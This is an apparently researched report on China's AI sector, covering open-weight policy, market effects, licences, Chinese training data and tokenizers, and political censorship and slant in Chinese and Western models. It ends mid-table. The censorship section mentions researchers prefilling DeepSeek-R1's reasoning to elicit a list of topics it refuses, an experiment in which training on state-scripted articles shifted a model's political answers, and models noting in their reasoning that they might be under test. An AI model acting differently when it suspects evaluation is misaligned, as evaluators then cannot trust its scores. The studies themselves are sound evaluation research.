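ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* gives the opposite account, in which companies found a way to recover from the shock of ChatGPT, officials then began to praise open source, and little money followed. The dates do not entirely fit, because official support for open source is older than ChatGPT. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that the phrase Xi Jinping used in July 2026 to encourage "open source and openness" goes back to the 2017 plan. But the phrase then meant sharing software and technology in general, and the plan's drafters could not have had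 large language models in mind.

The companies' behaviour supports ChinaTalk's account. Under the same national policy, ByteDance kept its main Doubao models closed, Baidu prioritised closed models for years, and Alibaba released only some of its models. An instruction from Beijing would presumably have produced more uniform results. Hugging Face attributes the labs' similar choices to shared constraints on compute, cost and regulation rather than to any agreement among them. The growth in Epoch AI's count is also weak evidence for state direction, since many new Chinese labs appeared in those years and American open models nearly tripled without a comparable national programme.

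Beijing's greatest influence is its power to stop a release. Officials could have blocked DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, so Webster infers that they did not see releasing these models as an unacceptable risk. The companies appear to have chosen to release their weights for commercial reasons, with the government's approval and modest government funding.

### Who profits when the model is free?

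*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares how share prices moved after R1 and after Kimi K3. Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, measured the change between the closing prices on the first and last days of each period.

| | R1, 24–27 January 2025 | K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
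| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Tencent | +1.4% | −1.3% |
| MiniMax | no data | −17.1% |
| Z.ai | no data | −35.1% |

The American indices fell by almost the same amount each time, but different companies suffered most. Taboga's explanation is that R1 changed expectations about cost. DeepSeek put the computing cost of training the underlying base model at about $5.6 million, so investors worried that AI would need fewer chips than they had assumed. K3, which was not especially cheap, showed that there was one more supplier of a near-frontier model. That was worst for companies that had little else to sell. Alibaba and Tencent also train models, but they can earn money from cloud services and hundreds of millions of customers.

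Taboga warns against attributing the numbers to the two releases. Both periods were during earnings seasons, and the second overlapped with a wider drop in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. The periods cover only one and two trading days, respectively. The table also cannot show how R1 would have affected the share prices of Z.ai and MiniMax, because neither was listed until 2026.

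The K3 result is also limited as evidence about open weights because Moonshot did not publish the weights until 27 July, ten days after the period ended. Investors were reacting to a strong model and a promise to release its weights. Before K3, Z.ai had the highest-scoring open-weight model on a widely used index. Its shares might have fallen just as far if Moonshot had announced a closed model of the same quality.

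Events after R1 support Taboga's broader argument that free models move profits around the industry without eliminating them. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many models, weekly use of the four largest US labs' closed models rose from 0.34 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 13.19 trillion in July 2026. Their share of the total fell from 64 to 23 percent because use of other models grew faster. Nvidia, which had the largest loss in the table's first column, had revenue of $82 billion in the quarter ending in April 2026, up from $44 billion a year earlier. Taboga sees a precedent in the 1990s, when free web-server software helped create a larger market for paid databases and, later, cloud computing.

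### Licence fees and closed flagships

If the profits go to whoever owns the chips and the customers, the start-ups will struggle to make money. Z.ai lost nearly 3 billion yuan in 2024 on revenue of about 312 million, according to its listing prospectus. Moonshot had annual recurring revenue of $300 million in June 2026, when it was reportedly seeking a listing at a valuation of about $30 billion. American labs can cover their losses with far larger investments. ChinaTalk estimated that investors from the Gulf states had put about $100 million into MiniMax and Z.ai, and about $15 billion into Anthropic and OpenAI.

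Moonshot responded by changing its licence. The Kimi K2 licence, quoted by Willison (2026), required only that products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue display the model's name. The licence in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* keeps that rule and adds one for companies that sell access to models. Such a company must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if it and its affiliates have total revenue above $20 million over any 12 months.

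According to Interconnected, this threshold is so low that almost every cloud platform passes it. Other companies can still use K3 internally for free, and a shop can build it into a customer-service feature without an agreement. But Amazon would need an agreement with Moonshot to offer K3 to its cloud customers, and Moonshot can ask for a share of the revenue. In July 2026, Goldman Sachs said other Chinese labs could start charging cloud platforms in the same way (Dina, 2026, *China's open AI models may start charging, Goldman says*).

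The terms can also restrict what customers do with the model. Databricks, an American data company that offers Kimi models, forbids its customers to use them or their output to train competing models, much as US labs ban distillation. The US government could also prohibit contracts of this kind, whereas a free download involves no such contract.

Other labs have kept models closed. In April 2026 ChinaTalk argued that China's open period was ending because the labs needed money. It cited two new Qwen models, Z.ai's GLM-5-Turbo, and the flagships of Tencent and Baidu, all of which were closed. The prediction was premature for the start-ups, since Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in June and Moonshot published K3 in July. It was more accurate for Alibaba, which launched Qwen4-Max in November without releasing the weights. Qwen3-Max had also been closed, although *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open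 weights* (Stan, 2026) presents the new launch as a break with earlier Qwen flagships.

Alibaba's managers and engineers seem to have disagreed about releasing model weights. Cheung and Wang cite Chinese press reports from January 2026 that the technical team wanted to publish everything, while management cared more about API revenue. The dispute may have contributed to the departure of Zhou Jingren, then chief technology officer of Alibaba Cloud. Alibaba may also have kept Qwen4-Max closed because of security concerns. Сизов reports that the company strengthened the model's safeguards after a series of incidents had raised fears about hacking with open-weight models.

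EconoTimes' *Alibaba Says Qwen4-Max Outscored Claude and Kimi in Coding Tests* (2026) reports that Alibaba promised to release smaller Qwen4 models soon. Releasing the small models while keeping the largest one closed suits a cloud company, because the small models attract developers and the largest one earns money on Alibaba's own servers. Start-ups such as Z.ai and Moonshot would find this harder to copy. If either closed its best model, it would again be selling an API that many foreign companies refuse to use, and it would lose the outside hosts that make up for its lack of chips.

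Labs can still delay the release of their weights. Moonshot sold access to K3 for 11 days before publishing the weights, and Z.ai launched GLM-5.4 in November with the weights to follow. A longer delay would give a lab more time as the only seller of access to its model without keeping the weights closed permanently. The start-ups seem more likely to lengthen these delays and charge companies that host their models than to return to fully closed models.

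## How much do Chinese-language data shape the models?

Qwen, DeepSeek and other Chinese models handle Mandarin better than comparable Western models, but they seem to learn mostly from English. They are often described as "Chinese-focused", which is only partly true. A lab that gives its model away to developers around the world needs it to work well in English. If the models were mainly trained on Chinese, language could divide the industry by itself, whatever governments did, because Chinese and Western labs would be training on different bodies of text.

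### How much Chinese text there is

Many labs start with Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that a non-profit organisation updates about once a month. *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 45.14 percent of its text is English and 5.19 percent is Chinese, although China has about 17 percent of the world's people. Each monthly crawl still contains roughly a terabyte of Chinese text. The Next Web's *China’s new AI bottleneck isn’t chips* (2026) puts Chinese at 1.3 percent of web content, but that figure comes from W3Techs, which counts websites, regardless of how much text each one contains.

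Much of the Chinese text is junk. Zhang and colleagues took 1 percent of the Chinese text from each February crawl between 2021 and 2026, found the most frequent character strings, and classified them with the help of web searches. In 2026, strings associated with pornography, gambling and other unwanted material made up 79.5 percent of the total, up from 34.8 percent in 2024. But the researchers counted only strings of three or more Chinese characters. Most everyday Chinese words have one or two, and spam pages repeat the same long phrases, so the share of junk in the text as a whole is probably much lower.

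Cleaning removes most of the unwanted strings from Chinese text. Measured the same way, they made up 83.4 percent of the Chinese part of OSCAR, a lightly filtered collection drawn from Common Crawl, but less than 1 percent of five carefully selected Chinese corpora. A lab can therefore get clean Chinese text, though it has to discard a lot to do so.

Many Chinese writers also publish where crawlers can't reach. Common Crawl skips pages that require a login, as *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) points out, so it misses a lot of social media in every language. The loss is probably greater in Chinese, because newspapers, companies and bloggers in China publish so much inside WeChat. The Next Web reports that neither WeChat nor Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, shares data with outside developers. Their owners, Tencent and ByteDance, may be able to train on some of this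 material, but neither DeepSeek nor OpenAI has access to it.

Older Chinese pages have been disappearing too. By official counts, China had 5.3 million websites in 2017 and 3.9 million in 2023. In May 2024 the blogger He Jiayan reported that a Baidu search for pages about Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, dated between 1998 and 2005 returned only one result. Baidu's date filter may partly explain this, and old pages disappear outside China too. The Pew Research Center found that 38 percent of a sample of web pages from 2013 were gone ten years later. Common Crawl has collected pages since 2008, so labs can still use its copies of some that have disappeared.

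### Public corpora and the state's data plans

Chinese officials now treat language data as strategic infrastructure. In *Why data may become China’s most durable advantage in the AI race*, Chen (2026) cites analysts who consider data a "more winnable" contest for China than chips. In June 2026 the National Data Administration announced a plan to build training datasets by 2028 for manufacturing, energy, health care, finance, agriculture, self-driving cars and robots. In *The world faces an AI data crunch*, Jiang (2026) describes the plan as a foundation for the AI+ Initiative.

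Other projects collect text. In July the Chinese Academy of Sciences (2026) launched AoCang, a corpus of research papers, patents, scientific books and data. Version 4.0 of the Chinese Internet Basic Corpus followed in September. Cowhig (2026) translated its announcement in *Keeping PRC AI Training Data Ideologically Pure* and suspects that the compilers may also filter out politically unwelcome material. State messaging is already common in open web data. *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?* matched 1.64 percent of the Chinese documents in one large corpus to state-coordinated sources.

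*Construction, Sharing and Opening of AI Public Corpora* (2026), a study of Chinese local governments, concludes that public corpora are still at an early, exploratory stage. Some publishers are also resisting the use of their books to train AI. Huaxia Publishing House, for example, printed a warning in a new translation that forbids anyone to train AI on it. In the United States, Anthropic bought millions of printed books, scanned them and destroyed the originals.

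A shortage of Chinese text probably doesn't explain why Chinese models trail American ones in the skills that matter most to programmers, although The Next Web argues that it explains part of the gap between the two. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 was furthest behind in translating programs from one programming language to another and in attacking browser software. Training on more Chinese novels and newspapers would improve neither skill much. The shortage is more likely to hurt a model's knowledge of China and its writing in Chinese, and Western labs that rely on the open web have the same problem.

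### How a tokenizer makes Chinese cheap or expensive

Before a model processes a sentence, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Developers build the vocabulary by running an algorithm over a sample of text. The algorithm starts with very short units, finds the pair that occurs side by side most often, and adds that pair to the vocabulary as a new token. It then repeats the search, so common words and phrases become single tokens. If the sample contains little Chinese, few Chinese words become single tokens.

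A model has to read a character missing from its vocabulary as a series of bytes. In UTF-8, the standard way of storing text, an English letter takes one byte and a common Chinese character takes three. The character 哲, the first half of the word for philosophy, is stored as the bytes E5, 93 and B2. Meta's first LLaMA model, released in 2023, had no token for 哲, so it needed three tokens to read it, one for each byte.

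Cui, Yang and Yao (2023), in *Efficient and Effective Text Encoding for Chinese LLaMA and Alpaca*, added about 18,000 Chinese tokens to LLaMA's vocabulary and compared the two tokenizers on this sentence:

人工智能是计算机科学、心理学、哲学等学科融合的交叉学科。

The example sentence means that artificial intelligence is an interdisciplinary field combining computer science, psychology, philosophy and other subjects. It has 28 characters, including punctuation. LLaMA's tokenizer has single tokens for 25 of them and encodes the other three as nine byte tokens. With a marker at the start, the total is 35 tokens. The extended tokenizer has a single token for the whole phrase 人工智能 ("artificial intelligence") and uses 16 tokens in total.

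| Tokenizer | Size of vocabulary | Tokens for the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA (2023) | 32,000 | 35 |
| Chinese LLaMA (2023) | 49,953 | 16 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 129,280 | about 17 |

The last figure is an estimate from DeepSeek's own rule of thumb, 0.6 tokens per Chinese character.

At $1 per million tokens, a customer would pay $35 to process a million Chinese sentences like this one with the first LLaMA's tokenizer and $16 with the extended one. The first LLaMA could handle 2,048 tokens at a time, enough for 58 such sentences, while the extended version could fit 128 within the same limit. The extended version also wrote Chinese about twice as fast, because a model produces its answer one token at a time.

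Other extensions reduced token counts somewhat less. *Ziya2* (2023) reports an improvement of about 34 percent over Llama 2's tokenizer on 10 gigabytes of Chinese text. *Rethinking LLM Language Adaptation* (2024) reports that the number of tokens fell by 43.9 percent for a Chinese version of Llama 2 and by 32.6 percent for a Chinese version of Mixtral, a French model.

A better tokenizer does not necessarily make a better model. Mixtral with an extended vocabulary did no better on Chinese or English tasks than Mixtral with its original vocabulary. Cui and colleagues reported that their extended LLaMA was better at Chinese, but they had also trained it on at least 20 gigabytes of Chinese text, which probably accounts for much of the improvement.

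Western developers have since enlarged their vocabularies as well, so the extra cost of using Chinese on their models, which was large in 2023, is now much smaller. OpenAI announced in May 2024 that GPT-4o's new tokenizer had cut a sample Chinese passage from 34 tokens to 24. But researchers soon noticed that many of the tokenizer's longest Chinese tokens were phrases from spam, gambling and pornography sites. The algorithm adds frequent strings, and OpenAI had evidently not cleaned the Chinese text it used to build the vocabulary well.

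### What the labs disclose about language

Chinese labs publish their models but usually don't disclose the language mix of their training data. Alibaba said only that a "significant portion" of Qwen2's data was in English and Chinese. DeepSeek said that V3's data extended "beyond English and Chinese". The Shanghai lab behind InternLM2, however, reported that English web pages made up 67.51 percent of the model's training text and Chinese web pages 18.95 percent.

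Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, estimated the mix of languages in each base model's training data from the model's output. They generated 100,000 passages of 1,000 tokens from each model with an empty prompt and identified the language of each passage. A model trained mostly on English usually produces English when given no prompt.

| Percent of text | English | Chinese | Other languages |
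|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 43.0 | 4.1 | 52.9 |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | 92.3 | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| Gemma 3 (Google) | 74.9 | 3.1 | 22.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) | 77.7 | 16.2 | 6.1 |
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | 73.4 | 22.8 | 3.8 |

By these estimates, Alibaba trained Qwen 3 on about three times as much English as Chinese, and its share of English was close to Gemma 3's. The main difference is that Qwen 3's data had more Chinese and less of everything else.

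The method has only been checked roughly. Meta published the language mix for Llama 2, and the estimated and published rankings of languages agreed well, with a correlation of 0.77 to 0.80. But a correlation between rankings can't confirm the percentages. The passages also came from small models in each family, and the language-identification program has no separate category for computer code, so it may have counted much of the code as English. Even if the figures are wrong by ten percentage points, English is well ahead of Chinese.

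If the estimate of 22.8 percent is right, about 8 trillion of Qwen 3's 36 trillion training tokens were Chinese. A terabyte of Chinese text is roughly 200 billion tokens, so even without any cleaning, Alibaba would have needed about 40 monthly crawls with no pages in common. The crawls overlap heavily, so Alibaba must have found a great deal of Chinese text elsewhere, generated some with other models, or trained on the same text several times.

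Alibaba advertises support for 119 languages and dialects in Qwen 3, up from 29 in Qwen 2.5. But languages other than English and Chinese together seem to have made up less than 4 percent of its training data, so a language can evidently count as supported with very little text.

### Do Chinese models speak Chinese languages?

*Do Chinese models speak Chinese languages?* (Wang, Jo and Mimno, 2025) tested how these choices affect a model's abilities by comparing six Chinese and four Western open-weight models, all small, on 21 language varieties. Chinese models built for the country's whole population should beat Western ones in Tibetan and Uyghur as well as Mandarin, while those aimed at neighbouring markets should have an advantage in Japanese, Korean or Vietnamese.

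Their first experiment used 997 English sentences and professional translations of them. A language model assigns a probability to every token it reads. Adding up the negative logarithms of these probabilities gives a total that is low when the model predicts the text well. The researchers divided the total for the English sentence by the total for its translation:

information parity = total for the English text ÷ total for the translation

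If the English sentence scored 100 and the Mandarin one 125, the parity would be 0.8. A higher parity means that the model handles the language more efficiently relative to English. In the second experiment, the models answered the same 900 multiple-choice questions about short passages in each language.

The Chinese models did better in Mandarin in both experiments. Otherwise the two groups had much the same strengths and weaknesses. Their average scores across languages had a correlation of 0.93 in the first experiment and 0.99 in the second, for models trained to follow instructions. Both groups were good at French and German and bad at Tibetan. Google's Gemma 2 had the highest reading scores throughout.

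Two labs with quite different priorities could still produce highly correlated scores, because almost any model will do better in French than in Tibetan. The reading test is better evidence of how similar the two groups are. Among the instruction-trained models, neither group had a consistent lead outside Chinese. All the models had 7 to 9 billion parameters and came out by early 2025, so the results may not apply to the largest models of 2026.

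The researchers also showed each model 101 texts in each of four minority languages, Tibetan, Mongolian, Uyghur and Kazakh, and asked it to identify the language. Most models recognised at least three-quarters of the Tibetan and Mongolian texts, but most failed on Uyghur and all did badly on Kazakh. Meta's Llama 3 was unusually good at recognising Uyghur, a language spoken mainly in China, while the Chinese model Baichuan2 came last in all four languages.

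Wang and colleagues see two likely reasons. First, developers compete on well-known tests, most of which are in English. DeepSeek, for example, reported R1's scores on ten English tests and three Chinese ones. Second, the Chinese state promotes Mandarin and does not require labs to support other languages. Chinese developers could probably collect minority-language text more easily than foreign developers can, but they have little commercial reason to do so.

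A larger test gave a similar result in November 2026. *Diversity in Unity, Theory in Practice* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 24,663 questions in Tibetan, Mongolian and Uyghur. About a third of the questions came from local material such as language examinations, folklore and traditional medicine. The table shows scores out of 100 on the tasks that use this material.

| Model | Tibetan | Mongolian | Uyghur |
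|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66.8 | 48.2 | 66.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.5 | 32.2 | 57.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 36.4 | 16.0 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3-Max | 38.4 | 28.2 | 47.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 40.0 | 15.5 | 49.2 |

Google's Gemini may have had an advantage because the researchers used it to write some of the questions, and used it and Claude to grade open-ended answers. But Gemini also led on basic tasks such as text classification and mathematics, where grading was automatic. Qwen3-Max beat GPT-5.1 in Mongolian and narrowly in Tibetan, so American models don't have a general lead in these languages. Still, there is no sign that Chinese labs do better in these languages because they are in the same country as most of the speakers.

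### Who leads on tests in Chinese?

Two tests from 2023 became the standard measures of ability in Chinese. C-Eval has 13,948 multiple-choice questions in 52 subjects, from middle-school level to professional examinations. CMMLU has 11,528 questions in 67 subjects. Some of its answers, such as those on traffic rules, are correct only in China. When C-Eval was released, GPT-4 was the only model to average above 60 percent on it.

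Chinese labs soon overtook it. In DeepSeek's December 2024 report on V3, the base model scored 90.1 percent on C-Eval, while Llama 3.1, Meta's largest model at the time, scored 72.5. On MMLU, a comparable test in English, the scores were 87.1 and 84.4. DeepSeek chose and ran these comparisons, but a lead of about 18 points in Chinese and 3 in English is hard to explain without its extra Chinese data. Scores around 90 percent left little room for later models to improve, and both tests had been public for so long that their questions could have leaked into training data.

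Chinese SimpleQA, which Alibaba researchers published in late 2024, is harder to pass by guessing because its 3,000 short factual questions are not multiple choice. OpenAI's o1-preview came first in the original test with 63.8 percent, just ahead of ByteDance's Doubao with 61.9. DeepSeek later reported 64.8 percent for V3 and 59.3 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, a much smaller lead than the one on C-Eval.

Chinese labs have not had a clear lead in reasoning, even in Chinese. SuperCLUE, a Chinese group that ranks models on mathematics, coding and other tasks set in Chinese, put OpenAI's o3-mini first in March 2025. Takase and Honda's tests on school mathematics problems, translated from English into ten other languages, suggest why. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B solved 95.6 percent in English and 89.6 percent in Chinese, while Google's similarly sized Gemma 3 solved 96.0 and 84.8 percent. Alibaba's additional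 Chinese data seem to have narrowed the gap between the languages, but Qwen was still better at mathematics in English.

Gemma's score on the Chinese questions rose to 89.2 percent when it wrote out its reasoning in English. Qwen did slightly better when it reasoned in Chinese. A Western model can therefore make up for weaker Chinese by reasoning in English and answering in Chinese. This helps with a mathematics problem but not with a question about Tang poetry.

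In late 2026, Chinese labs probably still had the best open-weight models for use in Chinese, since the strongest open-weight models overall were Chinese. Their models were more likely to beat the best closed American models on local facts, idiom and literary style than on hard reasoning. The American models were several months ahead in reasoning generally, and most of that ability carries over between languages.

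### What the two sides share

Takase and Honda also studied models that Japanese developers had trained further on Japanese text. Scores on mathematics and general knowledge rose with the total computation used to train a model across all languages, while scores on Japanese culture rose with the computation used on Japanese text alone. One Japanese version of Llama 3.1 nearly doubled its score on Japanese factual questions, from 30.7 to 58.3, but improved only from 53.2 to 60.0 on mathematics in Japanese. Individual models varied considerably around these trends, and the study covered only one target language. But if Chinese works the same way, Chinese text mainly gives a model knowledge of China, and the rest of its ability can come from text in any language.

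Much of that other text is probably the same on both sides. The Chinese lab 01.AI took 80 percent of the training data for its Yi models from Common Crawl, which Western labs also use. *CCI4.0* (2025), a bilingual dataset from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, takes most of its English web text from Nemotron-CC, a filtered version of Common Crawl that Nvidia published. Public code on GitHub is available to everyone, and programming languages use English keywords in both countries. Labs in both countries also try to score well on the same mathematics and coding tests, and some Chinese labs have trained on the outputs of US models.

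Nobody outside the labs can measure exactly how much Chinese and Western training data overlap, because neither side publishes its full data. Two models whose training data are each three-quarters English might have been trained on quite different English text. Labs also do not share their licensed books, private code or user conversations, but these differ as much between OpenAI and Google as between either of them and Alibaba.

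Language therefore explains little of the separation between the two ecosystems. American models write good Chinese, and Chinese companies have gone to some trouble to keep using them. Chinese models write good English, so American companies can build on them. China's loosely worded rule on mixing foreign and domestic training data has not stopped Alibaba from training mainly on English. Laws and company policies keep Claude and ChatGPT out of China, however good their Chinese is.

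The Chinese state's industrial datasets could eventually matter more than Chinese web text. A Western lab can download Chinese web pages as easily as a Chinese lab can, but it is unlikely to get the factory and hospital data planned for 2028. If those data prove useful for training, Chinese and Western models could diverge for reasons that have little to do with language.

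## Do Chinese and Western models give different answers?

Chinese and Western models often answer differently when a question is politically sensitive in China. On most other subjects, a model's country of origin is a poor predictor of its answers. The political differences are easy to demonstrate, but their causes are harder to identify because the training text, the developer's tuning, the hosting service and the language of the question can all change an answer.

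### Refusals on censored topics

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. They drew the questions from events that censors had suppressed on Chinese social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. They asked most models each question in 100 separate conversations. The table shows how often the models refused to answer when asked in Chinese.

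| Model | Year | Refusals (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Baichuan | 2023 | 60 |
| DeepSeek | 2025 | 36 |
| Ernie Bot (Baidu) | 2023 | 32 |
| ChatGLM (Z.ai) | 2023 | 10 |
| Five American models | 2023 and 2025 | 0 to 2.8 |

Some of the answers were badly wrong. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. Pan and Xu judged about 22 percent of DeepSeek's responses completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 percent for OpenAI's models. But Baichuan and ChatGLM, at around 8 percent, were no worse than the American models.

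A weak or generally cautious model would refuse many harmless questions too, so Pan and Xu looked separately at 30 less sensitive questions about Chinese politics. On these, the gap in refusal rates between Chinese and American models was much smaller. Pan and Xu also asked the questions in English. Models refused somewhat more often in Chinese, but the effect of language was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models.

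These results suggest that government content rules caused the refusals, but they don't prove it. ChatGLM, which refused least of the four Chinese models, came out before the rules took effect in August 2023, but it also came from a university group, which may have had different priorities. Three of the four models date from 2023 and are now very old.

Pan and Xu counted refusals by searching short answers for phrases such as "sorry" and "I cannot", so they missed evasive answers without them. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) suggests that this method would miss more evasive answers in Chinese than in English. The four Chinese models it tested deflected political requests in 23 percent of their answers in Chinese, for instance by sending the user to official channels, but in only 2 percent of their answers in English.

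### Descriptions of political figures

In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) tested models' political leanings indirectly. They had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures in the six official UN languages. They then showed each description to the same model in a new conversation and asked it to rate what the writer probably thought of the person, on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. Claude, for example, rated its description of Edward Snowden as neutral.

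American models writing in English were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. Chinese models writing in Chinese were more favourable to Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Soviet leaders, with some exceptions. This comparison changes both the model's nationality and the language, so it can't show which mattered. When Buyl and colleagues averaged the results by language and by region separately, each made a difference, generally in the same direction.

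Models from the same country also disagreed. The American models differed on progressive values, and the Chinese ones split into a more international group and a more domestic one. Because each model graded its own descriptions, some of the differences may come from the grading. Buyl and colleagues declined to say which models were neutral because they doubt that ideological neutrality is possible.

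### Telling four causes apart

A model may favour Beijing because its training text contains a lot of state media and little of what the censors removed. Its developer may also have tuned it, after pretraining, to refuse certain questions or give approved answers. The company hosting the model can add a filter that blocks a question or deletes a reply, whatever the model would have written. The model may also treat the language of the question as a clue to who is asking. Testing for each of these causes requires a different comparison.

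| Possible cause | Comparison | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | Copies of one model trained on different texts | The copies give different answers |
| Deliberate tuning | The same request about China and about other countries, using downloaded weights | The model resists mainly when the request is about China |
| Host's filter | The official service and the downloaded weights | Only the official service blocks the question |
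| Language of the question | The same model asked in Chinese and in English | The answers differ |

The comparisons don't fully separate the causes. A model learns Chinese from Chinese text and may also have received most of its political tuning in Chinese, so a difference between its answers in Chinese and in another language can come from the text, the tuning or both.

In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of training text directly by training copies of Meta's Llama 2 on three kinds of Chinese text: news articles scripted by the government, other state-controlled news on the same topics, and ordinary web pages. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time. The other texts had a weaker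 effect. The original model answered yes when asked whether China was an autocracy, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles it called China a democratic country.

Training text can therefore produce a slant that nobody at the lab intended. State-coordinated material is a small part of Chinese web text, but Waight and colleagues found that it makes up as much as 24 percent of documents mentioning certain leaders and institutions. However, Llama 2 had been trained on little Chinese text before the experiment, so it may have been unusually easy to influence.

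The evidence for deliberate tuning is less direct, because labs don't publish the examples they use. China Media Project's *Tokens of AI Bias* (2026) describes how the researchers Can Rager and David Bau wrote the opening words of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and let the model continue. It produced a list of topics it was supposedly trained to refuse, and a completely different list in Chinese. Such lists are suggestive, but a model can also generate a plausible but false account of its own training. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identified a pattern of internal activity in both R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 that its researchers associate with alignment to the Chinese government. This shows that the tendency is in the models themselves, but not whether it came from tuning or from the training text.

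In *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026), DeepSeek and four Western models rated how acceptable people's behaviour was in scenarios written in Mandarin and English. DeepSeek differed most from the others on Mandarin scenarios about institutions, such as one involving corruption. It differed less on other Mandarin scenarios and on institutional scenarios in English. The study attributes this to content moderation, but Chinese writing about corruption could have had the same effect.

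### Filters added by the host

*InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested 19 models on political claims, including 200 claims critical of China that had appeared in mainstream Western reporting or human rights documents. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96 percent of the harmless political requests and 18 percent of the China-critical ones. The compliance rate of Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 64 percentage points lower for the China-critical requests. Moonshot's API blocked 55 of those 200 requests, but these blocks can account for at most 27.5 points of the gap, so most of it came from the model.

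Studies conflict on whether DeepSeek-R1's unusual answers on subjects sensitive in China come from the model or its host. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) asked 100 questions on such subjects and measured how far each model's answers departed from those of a mostly Western comparison group. R1's answers departed unusually far, but those from a copy hosted by Amazon did not, which suggests that the host was responsible. Neither version gave unusual answers on American politics. But the R1dacted study, which CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment* summarises, ran the downloaded weights locally and still found censorship.

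Both findings could be right if DeepSeek's service adds restrictions to a model that is already somewhat censored. Amazon may also have used different settings or instructions, and a measure of how far a model departs from others on average could miss a moderate slant. A user who downloads a Chinese model avoids the host's filter but may keep whatever the developer trained into the weights.

### The language of the question

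*How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026), a study for the testing company Vals AI, tested recent models on hundreds of politically sensitive questions. Most models, including American ones, gave answers more favourable to China in the simplified characters used on the mainland than in English, Russian or Spanish. The gap was much larger for the Chinese models. Answers were also slightly more favourable in simplified characters than in the traditional ones used in Taiwan and Hong Kong.

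Ozerov suspected that models were guessing what kind of answer the user expected, and tested this by telling them they were working inside a company in a particular country. Some gave answers more favourable to China when the company was in mainland China than when it was in the United States. The question and its language were the same in both cases, so training text alone can't explain the difference.

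Prompting in Chinese doesn't always produce the more official answer. When the China Media Project asked Qwen whether negative foreign opinion of China threatened national security, the Chinese and Danish replies openly discussed how the state manages public opinion. The English reply followed the leadership's priorities more closely, according to Lingua Sinica's *Alibaba's AI Bias Problem*. That was one question to one model, but labs may well tune some answers for foreign readers.

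### From silence to endorsement

In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones and found that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives. Its later test of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking used a larger set of questions, so the scores are not comparable. Kimi's answers agreed with about 26 percent of the Party's talking points in Chinese, 7 percent in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI presents these scores as a measure of censorship, although they count answers that agree with the Party, not refusals to answer. CAISI's spring 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro reported capability and cost but no score for Party narratives.

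In Ozerov's test, DeepSeek's latest model still refused often. Most other recent Chinese models rarely did, and many endorsed the official position instead. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) describes a similar change in models that interpret images. Counting only refusals would make this shift look like an improvement, but users can recognise a refusal more easily than a slanted answer.

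The Chinese models vary widely. GLM-5.3 Flash answered yes when asked whether China violates human rights, and cited the United Nations, journalists and academic researchers. In Ozerov's overall ranking, DeepSeek R1 leaned furthest towards Beijing and xAI's Grok 4.7 least, but the two national groups overlapped. Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro, for example, leaned less towards Beijing than Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

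Other evaluators have reported stronger results. According to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), the German company Aleph Alpha tested models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot on 967 sensitive topics and got balanced answers 17 to 41 percent of the time. In *Chinese AI Models Register a 60 Percent Fail Rate in NewsGuard Audit*, Lin and Sadeghi (2025) found that five Chinese chatbots failed to give accurate information in 60 percent of their responses about false claims that Beijing promotes.

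These scores depend on what the evaluator counts as bias or error. NewsGuard's examples of false claims include "Taiwan is a part of China", which is a disputed claim of sovereignty rather than an invented fact about an election. Ozerov counts an answer as pro-China if it portrays the Chinese government positively by Western liberal-democratic standards. The scores also depend on how questions are asked. When Ozerov demanded yes-or-no answers, some models' scores changed substantially, and models more often wrote in their reasoning that they might be taking a test.

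### Western refusals and slants

Waight and colleagues also asked American models the same political questions in Chinese and English, and had another model judge which answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions. If language made no difference, the Chinese answer would be judged more favourable about half the time.

| Model | Chinese answer more favourable (percent) |
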